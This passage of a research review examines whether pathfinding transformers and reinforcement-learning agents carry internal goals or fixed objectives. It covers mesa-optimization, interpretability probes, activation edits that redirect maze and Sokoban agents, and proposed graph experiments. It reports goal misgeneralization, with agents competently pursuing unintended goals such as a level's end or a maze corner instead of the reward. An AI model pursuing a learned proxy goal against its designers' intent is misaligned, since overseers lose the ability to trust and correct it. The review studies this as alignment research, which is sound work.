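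Arghal and colleagues found a similar preference in a much larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, which they tested in grids containing a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, so that the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes and one had a useless key on it, the model took the key 67.3% of the time.

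The model's behavior is evidence against it having an objective of collecting keys. It fetched the key every time it needed one, so if collecting keys were also an objective in itself, it should have fetched the useless key far more often than 17% of the time. A tendency to move towards an object that the prompt describes as useful explains the results better. This is still only a partial explanation, because a weak objective of collecting keys, outweighed by the length of a detour, would produce much the same figures.

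### What would count as evidence inside the network?

The answer depends on how "objective" is defined. *High level interpretability* defines an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to the target outcome. The mechanism may be a simple heuristic, so a thermostat's stored temperature counts as an objective. On this definition, almost any accurate pathfinding model has an objective, and the current goal is part of it. Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective.

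With the stricter definition, each description predicts something different inside the network:

| Description | What researchers should find | What an intervention should do |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed objective | The same components score possible outcomes against the goal on every prompt | Changing how they score makes the model competently pursue something else, such as avoiding the named node |
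| A different objective on every prompt | The network builds a scoring rule for the current goal in its activations, and later layers use it without reading the goal again | Copying the whole rule from a run with another goal, on the same graph, makes the model pursue that goal |
| No objective | The steps from goal to answer never compare alternatives | Changing information about other routes leaves the computation of the correct route intact |

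A network could fit both of the first two rows, as A\* does. The important difference is between those rows and the last one.

Probes alone can't distinguish a model's objective from other information it uses to choose actions. *High level interpretability* reports probes on a network trained to guide a mouse to cheese in pictures of mazes. The positions of the cheese and the mouse were both readable in the middle and later layers, while the position of an irrelevant red gem was only about as readable as in an untrained network. The network plausibly needs both the cheese and mouse positions to choose a move, but only the cheese looks like a goal. By the post's own account, its methods can't yet make this distinction.

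Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a good reason to doubt that a single detector could recognize goals in any network, but a much weaker reason to doubt a study that traces one network's computation step by step and tests each step, as Brinkmann and colleagues did.

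Brinkmann and colleagues' results favour the description in which the model has no objective of its own, at least for paths of up to five edges. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so the climb from E to C to A never has to choose between routes. It is a search in the loose sense of working through the graph, but it has no alternatives to score. The causal scrubbing results support this, since replacing an attention head's output with its output on a tree with different side branches did little harm. That would be surprising if the output contained a comparison of branches. The feed-forward layers could still contain such a comparison, because Brinkmann and colleagues did not work out in detail what those layers do.

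The climb does seem to include a test for arrival. When the start is four edges above the goal, the head in the sixth layer does not act as a deduction head, so the model apparently detects that the climb is complete. But the climb starts at the node named by the goal token and ends at the model's current node. If this test is a criterion held in the weights, it checks for the current node rather than the goal.

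Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead network better fits the idea of a single fixed objective. It raises a possible next node's score if the goal is within reach from there, then moves to the node with the highest score. This rule is in the weights and takes the goal as an input, but Ma and Sojoudi put it there by hand. Saparov and colleagues' trained models may compare routes in a similar way, but the published analysis covers only the correct path, so it can't show whether the models score the alternatives.

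## What happens in networks whose goal is not given as a separate input?

The pathfinding models described so far were trained on goals that changed from one example to the next. This favours computation that works for any goal, because a shortcut that helps with only one goal is rarely useful. Training on a single goal doesn't favour general computation in this way. The network can learn shortcuts for that goal, either as part of its search or in place of one, and both would make it harder to redirect.

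### Why would training on one goal matter?

If a model trains only on the example tree and the goal is always E, it can learn the moves to A, C and E and ignore the goal token, so the goal-blind limit is 100%. If the graph changes every time but the goal is always the node labelled 7, the model has to reach 7 on graphs it has never seen. It could do so by climbing back from 7, much as Brinkmann and colleagues' model climbs back from the goal token. Only the starting point of the climb would then be specific to this goal, and someone who found it in the weights could replace 7 with another node. But if node 7 were always in the larger branch of the tree, the model could also learn to save work by stepping towards the larger branch, a shortcut that would be useless for most other goals.

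In the exchange about heuristics under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah asked why gradient descent wouldn't build shortcuts like this into a search that only ever has one goal.

The commenter who brought up Stockfish similarly argued that its rules for judging who is winning would not help with another goal, and that finding new rules would probably take a separate learning process. The commenter also expected specialized heuristics to multiply the speed of a search rather than increase it slightly, in which case a fully general search might be too slow to compete.

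Wentworth's reply, that heuristics depend mostly on the environment, rests partly on a method called relaxation, which drops some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution as a guide to the real one. For example, ignoring a maze's walls gives the straight-line distance to the goal. This heuristic works for any goal because it takes the goal as an input, whereas Stockfish's evaluation of who is winning does not.

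The disagreement is therefore about how much of a system's efficiency comes from facts about its environment and how much comes from facts about one goal within it. In a pathfinding task with random goals, nearly all of the efficiency has to come from facts about the environment. A system trained on one goal could rely on either kind of fact, and its success at that goal wouldn't show which kind it used.

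### Agents that kept their skills and went to the wrong place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on video games and then changed one thing about the levels. Each agent's only input was the screen image, which included the object that earned the reward but did not mark it as the goal.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
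|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a game of running and jumping | The coin was always at the right-hand end | The coin was anywhere the agent could reach | Usually ignored the coin and went to the end |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese was always in the upper right corner | The cheese was anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line was the goal | The maze held a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
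| Keys and chests, with a reward for each chest opened | There were twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

These are cases of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a different goal in new conditions from the one its designers meant it to learn. The CoinRun agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skills.

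Moving the coin is the closest equivalent in this game to changing a goal token, and it mostly failed to redirect the agent. The coin was always at the end of the training levels, so an agent could ignore it and still get a perfect score. A pathfinding model could likewise ignore its goal token if the goal were always the furthest leaf.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares helped more. An agent that ignored the coin could still have succeeded on at least 98% of the training levels, so a small advantage was enough for the agent to learn that the coin mattered. The maze with cheese needed more variation. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

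#### How do we know the agent was pursuing a goal at all?

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function *R*, and the other is a mixture of "devices", fixed rules *d* for acting. For a trajectory *τ*, the record of what happened in a run,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

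where *η* gives the prior probability of each reward function or device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent mixture explains its behaviour better on average.

Langosco and colleagues tested this measure in a small grid. A policy that always went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, as did a policy that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of only 0.07. The measure can therefore distinguish a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal from an incompetent one, but it uses only behaviour, so it has the limits that Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

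One further experiment examined part of the trained system. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall and kept going in all 114 runs that reached it. Someone inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

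### How far could researchers steer a maze agent from inside?

Mini and colleagues examined another of these maze agents, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5×5 squares. It is a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters, which processes an image in grids that keep the layout of the picture. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was less likely to do so when the cheese was further from the corner or from the square where the two routes split.

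About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. The researchers looked through them and found eleven whose activity tracked the cheese's location. They tested these by copying the channels' activations from one maze into another. When the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the deciding square in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both, the move still changed in 11%.

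These channels therefore carry mostly the location of the cheese, but a second measurement suggests that the other information they carry isn't negligible. Averaged over all open squares in 30 mazes, copying from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed the move probabilities by 1.26%, and copying from one with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%. Mini and colleagues found this difference somewhat smaller than expected, although they may also have picked channels that have an unusually large effect on moves in general.

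#### Writing in a new destination

The researchers next set a single activation in one of the eleven channels, number 55, to a high value at a square of their choice. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this over many squares, they removed the cheese and calculated

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where *π*(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> | *s*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the probability of the correct move at step *i* of the direct path to the square, and *t* is the number of steps. On 13×13 mazes the average was 0.647 for edits to channel 55 and 0.695 for edits to all eleven channels.

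These are averages per step, so the chance of walking a whole path without an error is much lower. An agent that makes each move correctly with probability 0.647 has a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step path without an error, and at 0.695 the chance is 2.6%. The agent may still reach the goal after a detour, which these percentages don't count.

Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any of the edits. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking the cheese, so the eleven channels are not the only route from the goal to the output, as a separate goal should be. The edits also worked less well at squares further from the path to the top right corner. Shah's argument would lead us to expect this from a network tuned to one region, but it isn't a clean test, because the unedited agent was also less likely to visit those squares and the edits improved its chances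 at every distance.

#### The pull of the corner

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run often made the agent behave as if the cheese weren't there, but adding it had no effect. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first, so the vector seems to encode a location and not a general interest in cheese.

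A similar vector for the top right corner had the opposite pattern. Adding it made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. Subtracting a vector could therefore suppress the goal that training was meant to instil, but not the one the agent had picked up by accident.

The pull towards the corner comes from the weights, and no object in the maze marks the corner as a goal. That makes it a better candidate for a fixed internal objective than anything researchers have found in a pathfinding transformer. But it may only be a habit of moving up and to the right, since the experiments don't show that the network compares outcomes by their distance from the corner.

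### An agent that changed its pursuits only when its weights changed

*Searching for Goals* set out to test Wentworth's plan on the simplified-Minecraft agent mentioned earlier. The game, Craftax, rewards a player for a long series of achievements, such as gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. The achievement worth pursuing changes constantly, and the input doesn't specify the current one. The agent is a transformer, trained for a billion steps, that works from a record of its recent observations.

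The goal probes that did no better than the raw-observation baseline were still accurate. The baseline was accurate too, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next step obvious. The researchers also added the probes' vectors to the agent's activations, but this didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

They concluded that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The probe result is weak support for this. If the observation already reveals the goal, a probe on the activations has little room to do better than one on the observation, whether or not the network uses a goal variable. The steering vectors' failure is better evidence, but only against goals stored along the directions these probes found.

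Copying weights from a retrained version did work. The researchers retrained the agent for 50 million steps on a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalizing large changes to the weights. They then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. With at most 1% of its weights replaced, it did as well on the new reward as the retrained agent.

This could mean that a small set of the network's weights evaluates actions against a goal. *Searching for Goals* calls the result inconclusive, because the edit may only have strengthened reflexes the agent already had, such as moving towards coal when coal is near. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent had also learned to do in ordinary training. Different goals also seemed to have their own sets of weights, with no common set that could be redirected to an arbitrary goal. The researchers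 credit the agent with "goal-conditioned reflexes" that can be at least partly retargeted, but not with long-range reasoning towards a changeable goal.

The training method may partly explain why so few weights changed, because a penalty on the absolute size of changes tends to concentrate them in a few weights. The researchers also had to train the agent on each new goal before they could transplant that goal, a step Wentworth's plan is meant to avoid.

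### Agents that plan, but always for the same purpose

Agents that play Sokoban give much clearer evidence of planning. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The targets' positions change from level to level, and the agent sees them in its observation, but the goal is always to cover them all.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network, which carries its activations over from one time step to the next. It has three convolutional layers and runs through them three times before each move. The researchers trained one linear probe to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both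 did far better than probes trained on the raw observation, which was not the case in Craftax. The agent's activations evidently contain a plan that linear probes couldn't read from the board.

They then edited the plan. Each of their test levels had a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as used. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

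| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits changed how the agent reached its goal but did not change the goal. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) came closer to changing the goal in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained a similar network with 1.29 million parameters, and their probe for box directions was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations with this probe changed the agent's moves as intended in 49.3% of cases. Editing with a second probe, trained to detect the agent's next target, worked in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% counting the best of several attempts.

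The target probe's F1 score was 54.3%, compared with 86.4% for box directions. The low score may reflect a poor probe more than the absence of a stored target. Later work on the same network also found that its probes had given weight to channels only correlated with the plan.

#### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

That later work is by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They read the plan directly from individual channels, most of which stand for one direction of movement. If the "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the network expects to push a box right from there. The network builds its plan in four steps:

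1. Weights that respond to the picture switch on a few squares next to each box and target.
2. Other weights extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a piece of path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

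Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The network trained on 10×10 boards, but its weights for extending paths also work on much larger ones. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 helped the network solve a 40×40 level. This supports Wentworth's side of the argument about heuristics, because rules for extending a path by one square depend on the grid and not on where a particular target is.

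The researchers say the network is a mesa-optimizer. It keeps competing paths and selects between them, which is closer to scoring alternatives than the tree model's climb from goal to root is. The 2024 paper had concluded, with low confidence, that the network did no such search, partly because a probe for the value of plans had failed.

It is less clear whether the network also has an explicit objective. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the strength of a path's activations as a learned estimate of its value. Training penalized the agent 0.1 for every step, but the activations are no weaker for longer paths. The network usually picks the shorter path because that path connects the box to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Its preference for short routes therefore comes from the timing of the search, not from the values it compares.

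#### Why nobody could retarget the search

*Searching for Goals* describes retargeting as infeasible in Sokoban, probably because the game has only one purpose. An experimenter could try to activate a false target inside the network, since eight of its channels mainly track the positions of targets, boxes and the agent. But if this worked, it would resemble moving a target in the picture, which the agent already handles on every new level. To give the network a different purpose, such as keeping boxes off the targets, someone would have to change the weights that start paths at targets, and the rest of the network was not trained to work with that change.

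### When training changes the goal

Someone who can't find a goal inside a network could train the network on a new goal instead. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measures what remains of the old goal afterwards. The agents walked through 8×8 mazes to an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Another 96 trained on one object and then on a second, which was sometimes the same as the first. The object was visible in the maze, but only the reward made it the goal, so the information about which object to seek had to be in the weights.

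The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on, with 100 runs for each pair. To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave every object a score and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)$$

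where *σ* is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training required this consistency, because these agents had never had to choose between two objects.

Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, and a goal from the first stage of training continued to influence them after the second. Brown and Young account for this with a simple model in which each feature has a value and an object's score is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the score reaches a fixed level. If all features are equally easy to learn and the fixed level is 1, the update is

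$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{1 - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

where *w* lists the values and *φ* has a 1 for each feature of the object and a 0 for the others. For an agent that starts with every value at zero, this gives:

| Feature | Trained on a red cross | Then trained on a red ring | Trained only on a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
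| Ring | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The red ring already scores 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red, so the ring shape gains only half as much value as it would if training started from scratch. The cross shape keeps all of its value. In this simplified version, the agent would choose its old goal, which now scores 1.25, over its current one, which scores 1.

The full model lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. The researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, and it then predicted the choices of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to account for only a small part of the differences between agents.

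These scores describe behaviour, and Brown and Young didn't look inside the networks for anything corresponding to them. Many small reactions to colours and shapes could produce the same choices. The results show that retraining a network to replace its goal can leave part of the old goal in place. Changing the goal token in a pathfinding transformer leaves no such trace, because the weights stay the same and nothing carries over from one prompt to the next.

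### How much of this applies to pathfinding transformers?

The maze and Sokoban agents compute similar things to pathfinding transformers but store them differently. Their convolutional layers keep a map of the board, so an experimenter can write in a new destination by editing the matching square in a channel. A transformer that reads a shuffled list of edges has no such map. The nearest equivalent of Mini and colleagues' edit would be to apply the transfer test to every copy of the goal. The success of their edit is a reason to try this, but not evidence that it would work past the first layers.

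The Craftax agent is a transformer, but its failure to respond to steering isn't a good guide to pathfinding models either. The agent had to infer what to do from a changing situation, while a pathfinding model gets its goal in one token and usually needs it at every junction. A probe's failure to find a hidden goal in the Craftax agent is therefore little evidence about how long a pathfinding network keeps the goal it is given.

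The misgeneralization results apply more directly to these networks, because they depend on the training examples rather than the type of network. Choosing goals at random prevents a pathfinding model from learning to always go to the same node, but the goals can still have something in common. Brinkmann and colleagues' training goals were always leaves, so their model might pass through a goal that is an inner node and continue to a leaf. That would be goal misgeneralization, even though the model redirects almost perfectly when the goal changes from one leaf to another.

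None of these studies directly tests the argument about goal-specific heuristics. Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin moved during training, but they measured only where the agents went. Mini and colleagues measured how well internal edits redirected an agent, but their main results concern a single network. A direct test would be to train one network on a single goal and another with the same architecture on many goals, then compare how far the same internal edit redirects each.

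## How could a pathfinding task be changed to test for a stored goal or a fixed objective?

A test can separate two hypotheses about a network only if they predict different results. In the standard task, the program picks each goal at random and names it in the prompt, so every accurate model takes the same path regardless of how it works internally. Changing the training examples can make models that work differently take different paths. The table lists five such changes. The versions for pathfinding transformers are proposals, and the last column gives a related experiment that researchers have run.

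| Change to the task | Bears on separate storage? | Bears on a fixed objective? | Related experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test kinds of goal that training left out | Only when combined with patching | Shows which rule the model learned | An agent that drives a simulated car |
| Use one goal rule and no goal token | Yes, if someone can edit the goal | Yes | Maze agents trained on one object |
| Give some prompts a goal token and the rest a default goal | Yes | Partly | Agents with some goals specified and others not |
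| Make the goal token agree with another cue, then set them in conflict | Only when combined with patching | Partly | Maze agents whose goal has both a colour and a shape |
| Add a goal-like object that the goal doesn't mention | No | Yes | A language model in grids with a useless key |

The predictions below are for the example tree, in which R leads to A and B, A leads to C and D, and C leads to E and F.

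### Goals of a kind that training left out

Suppose a model is trained only on leaf goals, as Brinkmann and colleagues' model was, and is then tested with an inner node as the goal. If the goal token is C, a model that learned to stop at the goal node outputs A, C, while a model that learned to pass through the goal node and stop at a leaf continues to E or F.

A model that ignored the token might also begin with A, C if it tends to step to children that are not leaves, as Brinkmann and colleagues' model does. Giving B two children, G and H, makes the test stricter, because the tendency then favours A and B equally and a model can reach both correctly only by reading the token.

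Another version keeps some node labels out of the goal position until the test. For example, node 7 might appear in the training graphs but never as the goal, and the test then names it as the goal. A network that reads goal labels the same way as edge labels should be able to trace the path back from 7, while one that learned a separate response to each goal label should fail. But the network could also fail because it lacks a skill, since it was never trained to read a 7 in the goal position. A model that stores one graph in its weights could also fail because its training paths never covered part of the route, as in *ALPINE*. Wrong paths would be better evidence of a different rule if they consistently ended somewhere in particular than if their endpoints showed no pattern.

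These tests show how far the learned rule extends, but not where the network stores the goal. To investigate where, an experimenter could repeat the transfer test with the withheld goals. A variable that can hold any goal should transfer C from one graph to another as well as it transfers E.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports a related experiment on MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. The researchers trained an agent to reach given positions, then used its value estimates to extract a model of how the car moves. By planning inside this model, they could handle kinds of goal that the agent had never trained on, such as reaching a certain speed, or reaching the top without exceeding a speed limit. A second agent, trained on four speed goals, yielded almost the same model, and the two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the car's true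 behaviour.

What these agents learned about their environment therefore depended very little on their training goals, which supports Wentworth's side of the argument about heuristics. But the researchers did the planning themselves, using the extracted model, so the result doesn't show that an agent trained on positions could pursue a speed goal if given one.

### One goal for every graph, and no goal token

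One could remove the goal token from the prompt and train the network on trees of many shapes, with every training path ending at the leaf labelled E. The network would then have to store the goal in its weights. It would still be unclear whether it stores the goal separately and whether it uses the goal to choose between outcomes.

Suppose also that E is always in the larger of the two branches below R during training, which allows the shortcut described in the last section. In one part of the test, the experimenter swaps the labels B and E, which puts E next to R. In the other, the experimenter keeps the original tree and tries to replace the stored E with D.

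| What the network learned | Path after the labels are swapped | Path after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A general search that starts from a stored E | E | A, D |
| A search tuned to E throughout | E | Still A, C, E, or a path that goes wrong |
| A habit of entering the larger branch | A, then onwards | No stored goal to edit |

The label swap identifies the habit, and the edit distinguishes the two kinds of search. A failed edit is ambiguous because the experimenter may have edited the wrong place.

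A successful edit would show that the network stores the goal separately, but not that it has a fixed internal objective, because it might trace the path back from E without comparing alternatives. A rule that ranks the leaves comes closer to requiring a choice. For example, every training path could end at the leaf whose label comes last in the alphabet, which is F on the example tree, or E if F is removed. An experimenter could look inside the network for scores attached to the other leaves, B, D and E, and raise the score for D. If the network chooses by comparing scores, its path should change to A, D.

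This still leaves a confound, because the network may finish the comparison before it starts searching. It could pick F by comparing labels and then trace a path back from it without ever comparing routes. Such a network would still be useful to study, because it would contain a search whose goal comes from inside the network. Wentworth's plan is for systems of this kind, which the standard task doesn't produce.

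Brown and Young's maze agents are the nearest trained equivalent. The agents' consistent choices show that training on one goal can produce a ranking of many goals, but they don't show whether the networks contain editable scores.

### A default goal for prompts without a goal token

A training set can also mix the two arrangements. For example, half the prompts could name a goal, and the other half could have a blank marker in the goal position and paths that lead to a default. The default could be the leaf furthest from the start, with ties going to the alphabetically first leaf, which makes it E on the example tree. *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers* gives the option of explicit or implied goals as one reason to study mazes.

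If the network has one goal variable that it fills from either source, the variable should have the same value after a blank prompt as after a prompt that names E. If the network has a separate route for blank prompts, the values needn't match.

The transfer test can then show what the network stores after a blank prompt. The second graph is a star in which R leads to G, H and I, with E after G, B after H and F after I. All its leaves are equally far from R, so its own default is B. The experimenter runs the network on this star with F as the named goal and copies in the candidate from a blank run on the example tree.

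| First step on the star | What the candidate probably carried |
|---|---|
| G, towards E | The goal that the network had worked out on the tree |
| H, towards B | An instruction to use the default |
| I, towards F | Nothing that affected this step |

Copying the blank marker itself would always give H in an accurate model, because it amounts to editing the prompt. A result of G would be more informative than the transfers described earlier, because the tree's prompt never named E.

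The evidence on a fixed objective is weaker. The default rule is in the weights, but the model stops following it whenever the prompt names a goal, and the blank marker may work as another goal token. Better evidence of a standing preference would be a bias towards the default even when the prompt names another goal. For instance, when the goal is D, the model's wrong paths should end at E, the default, more often than at F. Both leaves are children of C, so they are equally easy to reach. A second model, trained without any default, would show how many of these mistakes to expect anyway.

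Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied reinforcement learning agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice among them was often inexplicable. The researchers tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment determine the goal, acting as an unintended goal input.

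Dorn and colleagues' explanation suggests another confound for blank prompts. A model that seems to follow a stored default may be taking its goal from something else in the prompt, such as the order of the edges. Shuffling the edges of one graph many times would reveal this cue, because a stored default should stay the same. Other features of the graph would need separate tests, and researchers can test only the ones they think of.

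### A second cue that always agrees with the goal token

In this version, every prompt has a goal token, but in training the leaf it names can also be identified by another cue, such as being the last node in the edge list or the leaf furthest from the start. A model can get every training example right using this cue alone, so the goal-blind limit is 100%. At test, the token names B while the cue picks out E. A model outputs B if it follows the token and A, C, E if it follows the cue.

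The interpretation depends on which cue the model follows. A model that goes to the last node in the list has only taken its goal from another part of the input. If it goes to the furthest leaf regardless of the goal token, its weights hold a rule that overrides the stated goal, which is closer to a fixed internal objective. That rule could still be as simple as entering the deeper branch, so it would need the same internal tests as before. Patching could also show whether the token and the cue feed a single goal variable. If they do, replacing that variable should override both.

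A model may also output an answer, such as A, D, that fits neither the token nor the cue. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses this problem by measuring an agent's performance on both the proxy goal and the true one, and by testing it on levels where the two agree. An agent that succeeds only at the proxy has kept its skills, while one that fails at both may just be confused.

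#### The same training can produce different preferences

One of the maze agents from the last section was trained to reach a yellow line, then went to a yellow gem instead of a red line. This looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this behaviour in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze.

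In one experiment, researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and its training mazes. They then tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, although several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

Computers store yellow as a combination of the red and green channels, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either. The agent can recognise a green line as its goal if it relies on the green channel, but not if it relies on the red one. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour or shape therefore came from an arbitrary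 choice of channel, though there must also have been other causes.

The original mazes also had a visibility problem. Shrinking the picture for the agent made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time.

The same could happen with the pathfinding cues. A researcher who tests the model on graphs where the goal token doesn't name the furthest leaf may find that the model was following a third property that usually coincides with both. Training one network is also not enough to show what networks generally learn from a training set. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, only one both stayed highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

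### An object that the goal does not mention

The remaining change is to add a distracting cue. Suppose each graph has a marker beside one node, and in training the marked node is usually on the correct route. At test, the marker no longer helps identify the route. If the goal is E and the marker is beside D, a model that follows the goal outputs A, C, E. A model that relies heavily enough on the marker outputs A, D and can't reach E from there.

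A weak preference might not show up in this test, because acting on it costs the model its goal. Adding edges from B to G and from G to E makes it free. There are then two routes of equal length, one through C and one through G. If the marker is on C in half the runs and on G in the other half, the experimenter can calculate

$$\text{pull} = \frac{p_C + p_G}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

where *p*<sub>*C*</sub> is the share of runs through C when C has the marker, and *p*<sub>*G*</sub> is the share through G when G has it. A model that always goes through C whatever the marker does has *p*<sub>*C*</sub> = 1 and *p*<sub>*G*</sub> = 0, so its pull is zero. Moving the marker in this way keeps a preference for one route from looking like a preference for the marker.

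A positive pull would show that something in the weights favours marked nodes whatever the goal. This preference could still be a shortcut learned in training, when markers indicated the right route. A model with a fixed objective of reaching markers would also behave in other ways, such as accepting a somewhat longer path to reach one.

#### The language model and the useless key

Arghal and colleagues ran a version of this test on GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose goal comes from a written prompt. The model seemed to be attracted to useless keys. As reported earlier, its pickup rate was 17%, with 75% of its non-optimal moves going towards the key, and the pickup rate was 67.3% when the key lay on one of two equally short paths.

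The 75% figure is hard to judge as evidence because its strength depends on what the model would have done without the attraction. Suppose one move is optimal and the key lies diagonally in the other direction. Two of the three wrong moves go towards the key, so a model that made mistakes at random would score 67%. The model also made few mistakes, since about 97% of its moves were optimal.

The test also needs a baseline for accidental pickups. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an invisible object in their mazes, and their agents stepped on it in about 20% of runs on the way to the real goal. That figure doesn't apply to other grids, but it shows why 17% means little without such a control.

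For the two-path grid, Arghal and colleagues ran a matched control without the key. The model succeeded in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference of around four runs in about 100 pairs. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about six percentage points, so the key may have had no effect on success. The share of optimal moves was slightly higher with the key, at 76.0% against 74.3%.

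The 67.3% is more suggestive because it is well above half, but half is the right comparison only if the model takes each path equally often without a key. The results don't include how often it took the same path in the control grid. The squares visited with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average. Some of the difference between them could be chance, because the model's moves were partly random, so even two runs without a key would differ.

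#### Where could an attraction to keys come from?

If the attraction to keys is real, it has at least three possible sources. The model might have a standing preference for collecting keys. It might, as Arghal and colleagues suspect, have learned during training to associate keys with progress, as in many games. Or the prompt might have made keys seem important.

The prompt gives the objective as reaching the goal in as few steps as possible. But it also has a section on keys and doors, with a warning marked "Important" that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Its example includes a key and a locked door, and every turn ends with a line showing whether the agent is carrying a key. A model could reasonably take all this as a hint to fetch the key.

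Changing the prompt and the grid would help to separate these explanations:

| Change | Standing preference for keys | Association from training | Wording of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rules about keys and doors | Attraction stays | Attraction stays | Attraction disappears |
| Keep the rules but give the key an invented name | Attraction shrinks | Attraction shrinks | Attraction stays |
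| Make the detour to the key gradually longer | Model goes for the key up to a fairly steady limit | Key matters mainly when routes are nearly equal | No steady limit expected |

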